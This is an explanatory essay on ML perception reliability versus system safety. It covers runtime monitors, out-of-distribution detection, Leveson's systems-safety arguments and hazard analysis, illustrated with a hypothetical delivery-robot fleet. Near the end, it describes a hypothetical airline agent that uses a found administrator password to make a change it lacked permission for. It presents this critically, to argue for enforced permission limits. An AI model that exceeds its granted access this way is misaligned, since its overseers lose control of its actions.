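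*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that a network can give a confident answer to a normal-looking picture without activating the features the answer should depend on, which is a reason to check activations inside the network. *TRIM* tracks activations over several frames from a laser scanner, and it distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame at a time.

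Engineers can also train a monitor on past failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains one on labelled cases in which a detector missed a person. The monitor also uses a large general-purpose model, so it doesn't depend only on signals from the detector it checks.

*Plausibility checks* compare the output with physical limits, earlier frames or another sensor. A pedestrian can't be ten metres tall, and someone who was in front of the robot a tenth of a second ago is probably still nearby. One method in Rahman and colleagues' survey compares the two views from a stereo camera and tracks objects over time. It flags a possible miss if an object is missing from one view or disappears from later frames. This can't work if the detector misses the object in every view and frame.

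In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor checked a pedestrian detector against a written specification. The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor gave a warning in 29 of those. In one run, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, although the person was clearly visible before and after. In the two failures without a warning, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The paper calls this a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor, but the pedestrian is still unprotected.

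The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. According to the paper's calculation, the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6%, with 95% confidence. If 3.6% of the delivery company's encounters set off false alarms, there would be 720 a day.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many monitors check for unfamiliar inputs because models tend to do worse on them. However, a model can still be right about an unfamiliar input, or wrong about a familiar one. For example, a detector may miss a person half hidden by a lamp post, even though that is a familiar sight.

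Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much this matters. They used two types of network and three collections of small images, and combined each collection's ordinary test images with each of nine sets of unfamiliar ones, for a total of 54 combinations. Three of the nine sets contained new classes of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered on purpose to fool the network.

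They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using their knowledge of which set each image came from to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every ordinary one. In the 18 combinations with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It generally did worse on the other two kinds of image, where it also rejected many correct answers. It rejected no correct answers on new classes, because a network can't be right about a class it has no name for.

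Their brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 can illustrate both problems. The network was right about 93.7% of the original photographs and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 of each and rejects exactly the brightened ones:

| Photographs | Network wrong | Network right | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original | 63 | 937 | Accept all |
| 1,000 brightened | 196 | 804 | Reject all |

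The monitor identifies every unfamiliar photograph, but it catches only 196 of the 259 errors and discards 804 correct answers. It's also unclear whether a moderately brightened photograph should count as unfamiliar, but anyone with labels can check whether the network's answer is wrong.

The share of errors that such a monitor catches depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The delivery company expects about eight encounters a day with types that aren't in its log. Even if the detector missed all eight, the other 19 of its 27 daily misses would be of familiar types, so a monitor that flagged every new type would catch at most 30% of the misses.

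Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and found that the ranking changed when they counted errors caught instead of unfamiliar images caught. A company that chose a monitor by the second measure could therefore end up with one that catches fewer errors. For monitors that learn what normal activations look like, they suggest leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong. For one network this removed only 127 of 50,000 images. Across all 54 combinations, a simple box monitor trained this way caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

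These experiments used small images and artificial changes, so the percentages may not carry over to street scenes. The distinction doesn't depend on those percentages, and later work supports it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common monitors don't even measure unfamiliarity properly. Uncertainty scores flag hard but familiar inputs as unfamiliar, and distance scores flag any input with unusual internal features. They found that larger models and more data didn't remove the problem.

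### Judging a monitor by safety, danger and availability

A monitor that stopped the robots permanently would prevent every collision, so the company has to measure what a monitor costs as well as what it catches. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three quantities:

- *Safety gain* is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
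- *Residual hazard* is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect model.
- *Availability cost* is how much less of its job the system does because of the monitor.

The first two quantities add up to the danger from the model without a monitor. In the simplest version, all errors are equally dangerous and all needless rejections are equally bad. The three quantities are then the shares of all cases in which the monitor catches an error, misses an error, or rejects a correct prediction.

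Suppose that the delivery company's monitor flags 90% of misses and 2% of correct detections, and that a robot stops at every flag:

| Quantity | Calculation | Encounters a day | Share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 90% of 27 misses | 24.3 | 0.12% |
| Residual hazard | 10% of 27 misses | 2.7 | 0.01% |
| Availability cost | 2% of 19,973 correct detections | 399.5 | 2.0% |

Each day, the monitor fails to flag about three misses and causes about 400 needless stops. Only about 6% of its flags (24.3 of 424) are real misses because, as with the auditors' false misses, correct detections vastly outnumber misses.

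If one miss is as bad as 50 needless stops, the monitor is worth having, because the misses it catches are as bad as 1,215 needless stops and it causes only 400. But the robot can't reliably detect when it is in an encounter, so the monitor must also check images without pedestrians. In the earlier example of 100,000 clips a day, about 80,000 were empty. If the monitor also flags 2% of those, needless stops rise to about 2,000 and only 1.2% of flags are actual misses. Since it catches no additional misses, the monitor then does more harm than it prevents.

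The choice of what to count can change the result just as much. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car with an emergency brake. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while the experimenters added smoke, glare, noise and other faults to the camera images. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if a detected object appeared implausibly suddenly. They scored the same 53 runs in two ways:

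| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors when they were counted by image, with little downside. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut driving time by 80%. The car stayed stopped for the rest of a run after any alarm, so one false alarm could keep it stopped for most of the run. A car that could resume driving would lose less time. On the other hand, the simulated car stopped instantly, so the monitor prevented more accidents than it would with real brakes.

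The value of a flag also depends on the response it triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into actions. It applied five common criteria for detection and timing to each of 15 combinations of monitor and test conditions, and the monitors passed in 61 of the 75 cases. But in the main tests, where the robots were already good at their tasks, none of the 15 combinations provided evidence that using the monitor was better overall than never intervening. A different response to the same flags sometimes improved the outcome, but not enough to make the monitor worthwhile overall. The tests overlap, so the 15 results are not independent evidence.

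### A comparison with random rejection

Dario and colleagues used the same three quantities for their runway monitors. They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the model had not been trained on. The model made an error in 20.2% of the pictures. With all three monitors, the safety gain was 0.097, the residual hazard 0.105 and the availability cost 0.311. The monitors therefore caught about half of the errors and needlessly rejected about 31% of all pictures.

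A useful comparison is a monitor that rejects pictures by lottery. If it rejects 40% of them, it will catch about 40% of the errors without looking at anything. The published figures imply the following:

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle inside the design domain | 20.5% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar brightness, colour and so on | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal activations | 10.6% | 20% |
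| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Only the activation monitor did much better than rejecting pictures at random. This comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, which should reject pictures from outside the design domain even if the model gets them right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, because the combined safety gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected pictures independently at random would also catch mostly different errors. Dario and colleagues also consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

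### What flags can add to a reliability estimate

The company will want to use the monitor's records to estimate the miss rate because they arrive immediately and need no auditors, but it can't simply count flags. The monitor raises 424 flags a day, and counting each one as a miss would give a miss rate of 2.1% instead of 0.135%. Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. If the true miss rate doubled, the count would rise from 424 to about 448. If the miss rate stayed the same but the monitor flagged 2.2% of correct detections instead of 2%, the count would rise to about 464.

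The company could correct the count as it did for auditors' mistakes, but the result is again very sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the monitor flags 2.2% of correct detections instead of the assumed 2%, the corrected miss rate is 0.36%, almost three times the true rate. The company would need a labelled audit to notice the difference, and that audit would estimate the miss rate anyway.

Flag rates for each condition, robot and software version are more useful. If one robot has ten times as many flags as the others, someone should check its lens. If flags increase in one district, the company can look at clips from there before the next audit, and it can feed the flag rate into the alarms for changed conditions. But the rates don't rank conditions by danger very well. If the monitor's 90% and 2% apply in all three situations, a day's flags in the original weather mix are:

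| Situation | Misses flagged | Correct detections flagged | Flag rate | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 6.3 | 280 | 2.0% | 2% |
| Dry night | 9 | 100 | 2.2% | 8% |
| Rainy night | 9 | 20 | 2.9% | 31% |

The detector misses people 20 times as often on rainy nights as on dry days, but flags are less than one and a half times as frequent. A flag on a rainy night is far more likely to be correct, so someone with time to review only 30 flags should start with the ones from rainy nights.

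The records are most useful for choosing what to label, which is also how the daily audit uses the larger model's flags. If the auditors check all 424 flagged encounters and a random 1,576 of the rest, the standard error of the miss rate falls from 0.082 to about 0.038 percentage points.

### How monitors fail

The company also needs evidence for the 90% figure, but misses are scarce. Suppose its test produced 27 misses and the monitor flagged 24 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the share of misses it catches is about 71% to 98%. At the detector's usual miss rate, the monitor could let through anywhere from less than one to about eight misses a day.

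A correct warning can also come too late. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tests monitors for a driving model, compares their delays with the model's rate of ten plans a second. A check that takes longer than a tenth of a second finishes after the next plan is due. Checks that span a period of time are slower still. If the delivery robots' monitor needs a second of video to detect that somebody has disappeared, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. The company should count a miss as caught only if the flag arrives while the robot can still stop. If a fifth of the 24.3 useful flags are too late, the number of uncaught misses rises from 2.7 to 7.6 a day.

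Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, but a working monitor needs a single threshold. A common one accepts 95% of correct predictions. For the delivery robots, rejecting the other 5% would cause about 1,000 needless stops a day, not counting those caused by images without pedestrians.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how to set a monitor's threshold when nobody knows what will go wrong. They tuned 24 monitors on ordinary images, with or without examples of various threats, and then tested each on ordinary images and one threat, such as blur or a new class of object. The monitors did best when the tuning data included examples of the same threat, but a monitor is supposed to protect against problems that nobody foresaw. With no knowledge of the coming threat, tuning on ordinary images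 alone worked better than adding examples of eight other threats.

The measure that engineers optimise matters as well. Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by F1-score, and in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting monitor rejected every test image. This can happen when the tuning data contain too many errors. If 90% of the cases are errors, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 90%, a sensitivity of 100% and an F1-score of 95%. They had more success at balancing the two kinds of mistake with

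√(share of errors flagged × share of correct predictions accepted)

which is zero for a monitor that flags everything.

Finally, the monitor may have the same weaknesses as the model, for example when both depend on a camera with a dirty lens. A second sensor helps, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems with physical bodies, warns that redundant components may share software, calibration or a power supply.

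When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the runway pictures, the model's error rate rose from 20% to 82%. The activation monitor, which had caught 20% of the errors on normal pictures, now caught only 6%. It also rejected 46% of the pictures that the model still got right, so the model was more likely to be right about a rejected picture than an accepted one. One likely reason the monitor missed so many errors is that it checks the activations behind each detection, so it has nothing to check when noise prevents the model from detecting any runway.

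The monitor of brightness and colour caught every error in the noisy pictures, but only because it rejected every noisy picture. That may be acceptable if heavy noise is rare. Dario and colleagues recommend running such a monitor first and using the activation monitor on the pictures that pass. The delivery company should also measure what share of misses its monitor catches in each situation, because a share of 90% overall could be nearly 100% on dry days and far lower on rainy nights.

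## Why a reliable model does not make a safe system

By now the delivery company can estimate its detector's miss rate, notice when the rate rises and catch some misses as they happen. Even if it does all this well, it doesn't know whether its robots are safe, because the miss rate doesn't measure what happens after each miss or what can go wrong when the detector misses nobody.

Reliability measures how often a model departs from its stated function, with every departure weighted equally. Harm also depends on how severe the consequences are, who and what is nearby, and how the system's parts interact. People can come to harm even when every component works as specified, and many failures harm nobody. A model's reliability, however well measured, therefore doesn't determine how much harm the system will do.

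### Two detectors

Suppose two suppliers each lend the company a fleet of robots that has 20,000 encounters with people a day. The first fleet uses detector A, which misses 27 people a day, but only when the robots are moving slowly on the other side of a railing and can't reach them. The second uses detector B, which misses five people a day, all wheelchair users in the robot's path. Wheelchair users often can't move aside as people on foot usually can, and one in ten of B's misses ends in a collision.

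| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a day | 27 | 5 |
| Miss rate | 0.135% | 0.025% |
| Missed people within the robot's reach, per day | 0 | 5 |
| Collisions a year | 0 | About 180 |

B misses one in ten wheelchair users, but by the company's definition of failure it is more than five times as reliable as A, and a buyer who compared only the overall miss rates would choose it. If the fleet meets 50 wheelchair users a day, they make up only 0.25% of all encounters, so a random audit of 2,000 encounters a day would find only one of B's misses every two days on average. A separate miss rate for wheelchair users would reveal the problem, if somebody thought to measure it.

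The harm can also change while the detector stays the same. If the supplier replaced the rubber bumpers on B's robots with steel ones, more collisions would cause injuries, and the miss rate would still be 0.025%. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on software and safety, gives another example in a column for *Communications of the ACM*. A gun fired away from the shooter in an empty desert harms nobody, but it is far more dangerous when fired the same way in a crowded mall, even though it is just as reliable.

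### Accidents in which nothing fails

A robot might detect people ahead and stop, as its designers intended, but do so on a dropped kerb, the short ramp that wheelchair users need to get from the road to the pavement. A wheelchair user crossing the road could then be unable to get past the robot and be hit by a car. This could happen even if the detector found everybody, the brakes worked, and the route was permitted. An audit of the detector would find no failure. A more sensitive detector might even make such accidents more common, because the robots would stop more often.

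Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this a component interaction accident. Her main example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed while trying to land on Mars:

1. The landing legs unfolded during the descent and produced a brief false signal, which was normal and expected.
2. The software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed. Its engineers had been told that such a signal would mean this.
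3. The software shut down the descent engines, as its requirements demanded, while the craft was still in the air.

The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would affect each other, so making either more reliable would not have saved the lander. Reusing a component can cause similar problems. In her column, Leveson describes guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

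These examples depend on a strict meaning of "failure". For Leveson, a component fails only if it doesn't meet its requirements under the conditions it was designed for. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes haven't failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in so short a distance. Similarly, the company counts a failure only when the detector doesn't report a pedestrian in time, so blocking a ramp can't be a failure of the detector.

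### Failures that harm nobody

Many failures do no damage, either by luck or by design. Dong and colleagues, whose Reliability Assessment Model appeared earlier, treat a traffic-light classifier's mistaking red for green as critical to safety, but mistaking green for red as a matter of performance. Similarly, stopping a train at a green signal delays its passengers but does not hurt them. Engineers often exploit this difference by designing a system to fail into a safe state.

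People can also be unreliable in ways that prevent accidents. Leveson says operators have in many cases ignored a prescribed procedure because following it would have been dangerous in the circumstances. By contrast, she says the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened because the operators followed their training.

The same failure can also have very different results at different times. Leveson describes how the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open because the crew member who should have closed them was asleep. The captain couldn't see the doors and had no indicator light for them. Water flooded the open car deck, which had no dividers to contain it, and the ship capsized, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident.

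Leveson argues that the people responsible for the *Herald*'s design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made reasonable decisions with the information they had, without knowing how those decisions would combine. The accident did involve a failure, since somebody failed to close the doors. But the open doors alone can't explain the deaths, because the sister ship had the same failure and survived.

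### When the whole system is reliable

Leveson argues that measuring the reliability of the whole robot instead of the detector doesn't solve the problem either. A chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while releasing poison into the surrounding area. She separates a system's *requirements*, which come from its mission, from the *constraints* on how it may carry out that mission. The robots' mission is to deliver parcels on time. "Don't injure anyone" and "don't block ramps" are constraints, and a fleet could deliver 99.9% of its parcels on time while violating both every day.

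The distinction also matters for AI agents, because developers usually measure them by how many tasks they complete. Suppose an airline's agent has to change a booking but lacks permission to edit it. It finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, logs in and makes the change. The passenger has the right flight, so a test of task completion would count this as a success. A more capable agent might do this more often, because it is better at finding passwords. Rabanser and colleagues kept rule violations out of their combined reliability score for a related reason.

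Requirements and constraints can also conflict. Leveson gives the example of a pressure tank. Thicker walls make it less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure inside will be higher and the explosion worse. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, borrows this example and suggests that a valve to release the gas may be a better investment than thicker walls. It warns that developers who focus on making a model's mistakes rarer may overlook ways to make them less harmful.

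Two safety constraints can conflict too. In Leveson's example, the doors of an automated train must stay closed unless the train is standing at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. The robots have the same difficulty, because stopping protects the person in front but on a ramp can endanger somebody else. The company cannot tell from a miss rate which of the two to put first.

For Leveson, the system also includes the organisations that build, run and regulate it. Dietterich says she treats safety as a control problem, in which people have to keep the system safe despite disturbances. He lists budget cuts, staff reductions and new situations in the surroundings as examples. If the delivery company dismisses the staff who rescue stranded robots, the robots will block ramps for longer, even though the detector and the streets have not changed.

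### Working back from a safety goal

Leveson's position is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Many software reliability researchers would agree that a model's accuracy alone can't show that a car is safe. But they think they can still use probabilities to connect accuracy to safety, by starting from the harm that people want to prevent and working back to the component.

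Dong and colleagues describe one way to do this. Engineers first list the safety properties that matter to the people affected and look for *hazards*, which are system states that can lead to harm under some environmental conditions. They then draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to each accident. Finally, they choose an acceptable probability for the accident and calculate how rare each event in the tree has to be. Dietterich outlines the same process for a lorry on a freeway when a car cuts in from the left. He starts from an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours and derives requirements for perception, brakes, steering, brake lights and the controller's response time.

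Suppose the delivery company will accept at most one serious injury every two years from collisions with its robots. It estimates that one missed pedestrian in 100 is in the robot's path and fails to step aside, and that one such collision in 50 causes a serious injury. The fleet has 7.3 million encounters a year, so with a miss rate of *p* the expected number of serious injuries a year is

7,300,000 × *p* × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1,460*p*

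At the original miss rate of 0.135%, this is about two a year. To meet its goal, the company needs a miss rate of at most 0.5/1,460, or 0.034%, which means about seven misses a day instead of 27.

This is a much better basis for a reliability target than choosing a number that sounds high, but it also shows how such a target can go wrong. Detector A fails the target but causes no injuries. Detector B, with a miss rate of 0.025%, meets the target, and the formula predicts about one serious injury every three years. However, the formula assumes that one in 100 misses ends in a collision, and for B it is one in ten. If one collision in 50 still causes a serious injury, B will cause between three and four a year, ten times as many as predicted.

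The company could correct this by giving wheelchair users their own branch of the fault tree, with their own miss rate and chance of a collision. Dong and colleagues allow for this, since their trees can include different kinds of misclassification as separate events. Their argument also requires that the list of safety requirements cover all sources of danger and that the fault-tree analysis be sufficient. They refer to earlier work for the first condition and say a full argument for the second is beyond the scope of their paper.

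In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) estimate the probability of a death or a crash per mile for a whole self-driving car, so the accuracy of any one model is only background evidence. They suggest that a likely target is one death in ten billion miles, about a hundredth of the American rate in 2013. Showing this from driving alone would take about 30 billion miles without a death, according to the zero-failure formula.

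They therefore combine road testing with a prior belief. This belief could be based on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. If that system doesn't use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They also set a lower limit on the estimated death rate, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect. They consider trends in disengagements useful for planning, but warn against basing safety decisions on a falling trend. Disengagements could fall simply because drivers have come to trust the car more and take over less often.

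Both sides reject the inference that a car is safe because its detector is accurate, but they disagree about whether anyone can credibly estimate the probability of an accident. Leveson thinks people should stop basing their confidence on such estimates. She says most of these calculations include only random hardware failures, treat them as independent, and leave out software logic and human decisions. She has examined hundreds of accident reports and says that in virtually every case, an earlier risk assessment had found that the accident could not or would not happen.

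That record is good evidence that such assessments often leave out real dangers, but we can't tell from it how often. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a correctly calculated 1% chance of a serious accident. About ten will have one. Someone who reads only the accident reports will find about ten reassuring assessments, each followed by a serious accident, and won't see the roughly 990 assessments of systems that had none.

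Leveson also reports that virtually all the software accidents she has studied came from unsafe requirements, and none from errors in implementing correct and complete requirements. This may not hold for learned models. A detector that misses a pedestrian in plain view has failed to do what everybody wanted, and a lower miss rate would help directly. But the finding fits detector B if its test data contained no wheelchairs, since Kuwajima and colleagues would treat those data as its requirements.

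### If a failure means a harmful event

The company could respond by redefining a failure as any event in which a robot contributes to an injury. The probability of a year without a failure would then be the probability of a year without such an injury, making safety one kind of reliability. Zhao and colleagues take this view in a footnote, describing safety claims as claims about the failures that are relevant to safety. They see practical differences, such as how rare the failures are and how easily people can observe them, but no need for different statistical reasoning. Dong and colleagues use the same definition.

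*Dependability and its Threats*, an influential account of computer dependability by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, strengthens this objection. It defines a service as having failed if it departs from its specification or if the specification didn't adequately describe what the system was for. By that definition, the Mars Polar Lander's software did fail, because it switched off the engines in mid-air, which nobody intended. Leveson's chemical plant also stops being reliable once its function is defined as "to make chemicals without poisoning the neighbours".

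Leveson's examples also establish less than some readers think. In *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant pointed out that a single counterexample can refute a claim about all possible systems. It doesn't show how closely reliability and safety are connected in ordinary ones. Nor can a few counterexamples disprove that a system's safety is correlated with the reliability of its components, though another participant had credited Leveson with debunking that idea. Height and weight are correlated, even though some short people are heavier than some tall people. If the delivery company halves its misses in every situation and for every kind of pedestrian, it should expect fewer collisions.

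The objection is therefore right that safety can be defined as a kind of reliability. But the company's existing figure of 99.865% doesn't measure safety, because the company calculated it using a different definition of reliability. To measure safety this way, it would have to count injuries or calculate how often they will occur.

Counting accidents has the advantage of including those whose causes nobody had thought of. But serious injuries are rare, so the company would need about six years without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets its goal of no more than one every two years. During that time it would have to keep the robots and their surroundings essentially the same, and if the robots were unsafe, it would learn this from people being injured. The count would also miss some harm. If a car hits a wheelchair user who couldn't get past a robot, for example, the police may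 record a road accident without mentioning the robot.

To calculate the rate beforehand, the company would need to know

expected injuries a year = Σ (times hazard *i* occurs in a year) × (chance that it leads to an injury)

where the sum covers every hazard. In an open environment the company can't list every hazard, and it doesn't know the frequencies of all those it has listed. If "robot blocks a ramp" isn't on the list, it adds nothing to the total, however often it happens.

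Simulation makes the weighted sum easier to calculate, but it does not complete the list of dangerous situations. Dietterich describes a method in which engineers model normal operation, simulate dangerous situations far more often than they really occur, and correct for this with importance weights. In a runway-detection example on his slides, a related method placed 57% of its samples in regions where the system failed, compared with 0.6% for ordinary random sampling. That saves a great deal of computing. But if the simulator has no ramps, the sum will still leave out blocked ramps.

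Safety engineers also work with incomplete knowledge. The National Academies say that a system's safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system and its constraints, and *Safety* acknowledges that no technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. It would be unfair to demand a complete list only from people who estimate probabilities.

However, overlooking a hazard matters less when preventing accidents than when estimating their probability. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system but can still prevent whole classes of accidents. If the company limits its robots to walking pace, collisions will be less severe whatever their cause, so it doesn't need to list every cause or know how often each occurs. An estimate of the total probability of injury will be too low if it leaves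 out even one important cause.

### Hazards that are known and frequent

For some hazards, the objection is right in practice as well as by definition. The company knows that its robots sometimes bump into people, and a sensor in the bumper can record every contact. At the original miss rate, if one in 100 missed pedestrians fails to step aside, there will be about 99 contacts a year, enough to estimate the yearly rate to within about 20 either way with 95% confidence. Estimating reliability is a large part of estimating safety for this hazard, because the company can treat each contact as a failure and use all the methods from the earlier sections: tests with a fixed pass mark, separate rates for each situation, and alarms for an increase.

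Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, try to include more of this in the measure for a car's pedestrian detector. They argue that ordinary software reliability doesn't distinguish between overlooking a person on the road and overlooking a parking space. They prioritize pedestrians in front of the moving car, measure performance separately at different distances, and propose a minimum standard for the detector. They link missed pedestrians with safety and false alarms mainly with passenger comfort.

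This measure would have helped the delivery company choose between its two detectors. If the company counted only missed people in the robot's path, A would have none and B would still have five a day. The measure works because the danger of hitting somebody in front of the vehicle is obvious, and engineers can write it into the definition. It would not reveal the blocked ramp, because the detector reports everybody there.

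A company that wants to count harmful failures has to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that omitting the type can distort even an estimate of the total. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by allowing a dangerous one or by intervening needlessly. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior, with an assessor who is initially 90% confident that the monitor fails in at most about one in nine billion decisions.

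The kinds of failure make no difference as long as the monitor never fails. But suppose it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a wrong one. If the assessor knows only that the monitor failed, it must make roughly ten billion more correct decisions before the assessor can again be 95% confident. That number can rise to about ten trillion if the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred.

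Knowing that a monitor's failure was a needless intervention can increase the amount of testing required, because a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would almost never make that mistake and that nearly all its rare failures would be of the other kind. Under that assumption, the mistake is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who only counts failures overlooks this possibility, and so may think the conclusion is cautious when it isn't. If the starting belief allows that a good monitor never makes one of the two mistakes, a single mistake of that kind can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it.

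These are worst cases, with numbers far beyond anything in the robots' logs. The calculation also adds the two failure probabilities, so it treats a needless stop and a missed danger as equally bad. Still, it gives the company a reason to log who the detector missed, how close the person was and how fast the robot was moving. Where the records don't include the kind of failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split between the two kinds and using the lowest result.

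It can be difficult to tell which kind of failure occurred. If a robot stops and nobody is hurt, the stop may have prevented a collision or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad suggest using the data logged before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, and they cite earlier work that also modelled how other road users might have reacted. They caution that the answer depends on the simulation. For instance, the company would have to decide whether to assume that a pedestrian looking at her phone would have looked up in time.

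## Ensuring safety when the reliability estimate may be wrong

Every estimate the company has of the detector's miss rate could be wrong. The weather may change, auditors may overlook people in dark clothes, and a new kind of umbrella may go on sale. The company therefore needs robots that rarely hurt anyone even if the detector is several times worse than the company believes. The National Academies likewise say that learned perception will never be perfect, and that engineers therefore have to design the rest of the system with its errors in mind.

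### Finding hazards in the control structure

A system's *control structure* is a map of which people and components give commands to which others, and what information comes back. The company's managers set routes and speeds, remote operators can stop or move a robot, and the robot's planning software commands its wheels and brakes. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the innermost part of such a system as a repeating loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. The detector does only part of the analysis in this loop, and each action changes the surroundings that the system senses next.

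Leveson's method of hazard analysis, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), goes through the commands in this structure and considers four ways in which each could be unsafe. For the command "stop", the company might write:

| How the command is unsafe | What could happen | Has the detector missed someone? |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes | The robot drives into a pedestrian | Probably |
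| It comes in the wrong place | The robot stops on a dropped kerb, and a wheelchair user can't get off the road | No |
| It comes too late | The planning software is busy, and the robot brakes half a second late | No |
| It ends too soon | The robot sets off again while a child is still squeezing past | Perhaps |

The company does the same for "go" and "turn", and for commands from people, such as an operator's instruction to carry on past an obstacle. The list may still be incomplete, but it includes the blocked ramp.

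Next, the company ranks the hazards. According to the National Academies, engineers usually evaluate both the likelihood and the consequences of each hazard. The company can only roughly guess the likelihood, especially for events that haven't happened yet, so it ranks by severity first. If the blocked ramp leaves the wheelchair user stuck on the road, a car could kill them. If a robot at walking pace fails to detect an elderly pedestrian, it could break the person's hip, though a slow bump would leave a bruise. The company therefore ranks the blocked ramp first, above the missed pedestrian.

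### Constraints that hold whatever the detector reports

For the collision hazard, the company can start from the distance that a robot needs to stop:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *a* is how quickly they slow the robot. Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds and *a* is 2 metres per second squared on dry ground and 1 on wet ground. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1.0 metre to stop on dry ground and 1.6 metres on wet ground. At 1 metre per second on wet ground, it needs 0.8 metres.

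Suppose the company also fits a laser scanner, which measures the distance to solid objects and can pick up a person's legs at 1.2 metres in heavy rain. The company can then require every robot to travel slowly enough to stop within the scanner's range, a constraint that doesn't depend on the detector. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second can do this in the dry but not in the wet, so the company sets a wet limit of 1 metre per second. Since rain sensors break, the wet limit applies unless the sensor and a weather station both report dry ground.

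This constraint accounts only for people who are standing still. A child running at 3 metres per second travels almost four metres in the 1.3 seconds that a robot needs to stop in the wet. But the lower speed also makes any collision less severe, whatever caused it, because slowing from 1.5 to 1 metre per second removes more than half of the robot's kinetic energy.

The scanner needs an *independent stop*, its own circuit that cuts the motor and applies the brakes when anything solid in the robot's path is too close. The planning software can't override this circuit. The scanner contains no learned model and doesn't need to recognise people, so it also stops the robot for objects such as bins.

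The ramp needs a different constraint. A robot may not enter a dropped kerb or a crossing until there is room for it on the far side, the same rule drivers follow at a box junction.

Companies can constrain AI agents in a similar way. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting the agent's authority as if its account were untrusted. Permissions and separate checks that the agent can't waive enforce the rules. If the airline's agent runs under an account that can't open the shared folder, it can't use the administrator's password. A rising success rate would be a poor substitute for such limits, because in experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, longer chains of delegation between agents led to more unauthorized actions even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

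### Choosing a fallback and testing it

A *fallback* is what a system does when it can no longer carry on safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that no single fallback is safe for every robot. Stopping at once is the obvious choice for a delivery robot, but a sudden stop can be dangerous if a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone.

The company's robots slow down, move to the building side of the pavement, stop clear of ramps and doorways, and call an operator. This requires working steering and a known position. If a robot has lost either, it brakes where it is, which is less safe but requires less equipment. Doubt about a single object may need only a milder response. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify something 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, since it may then recognise the object.

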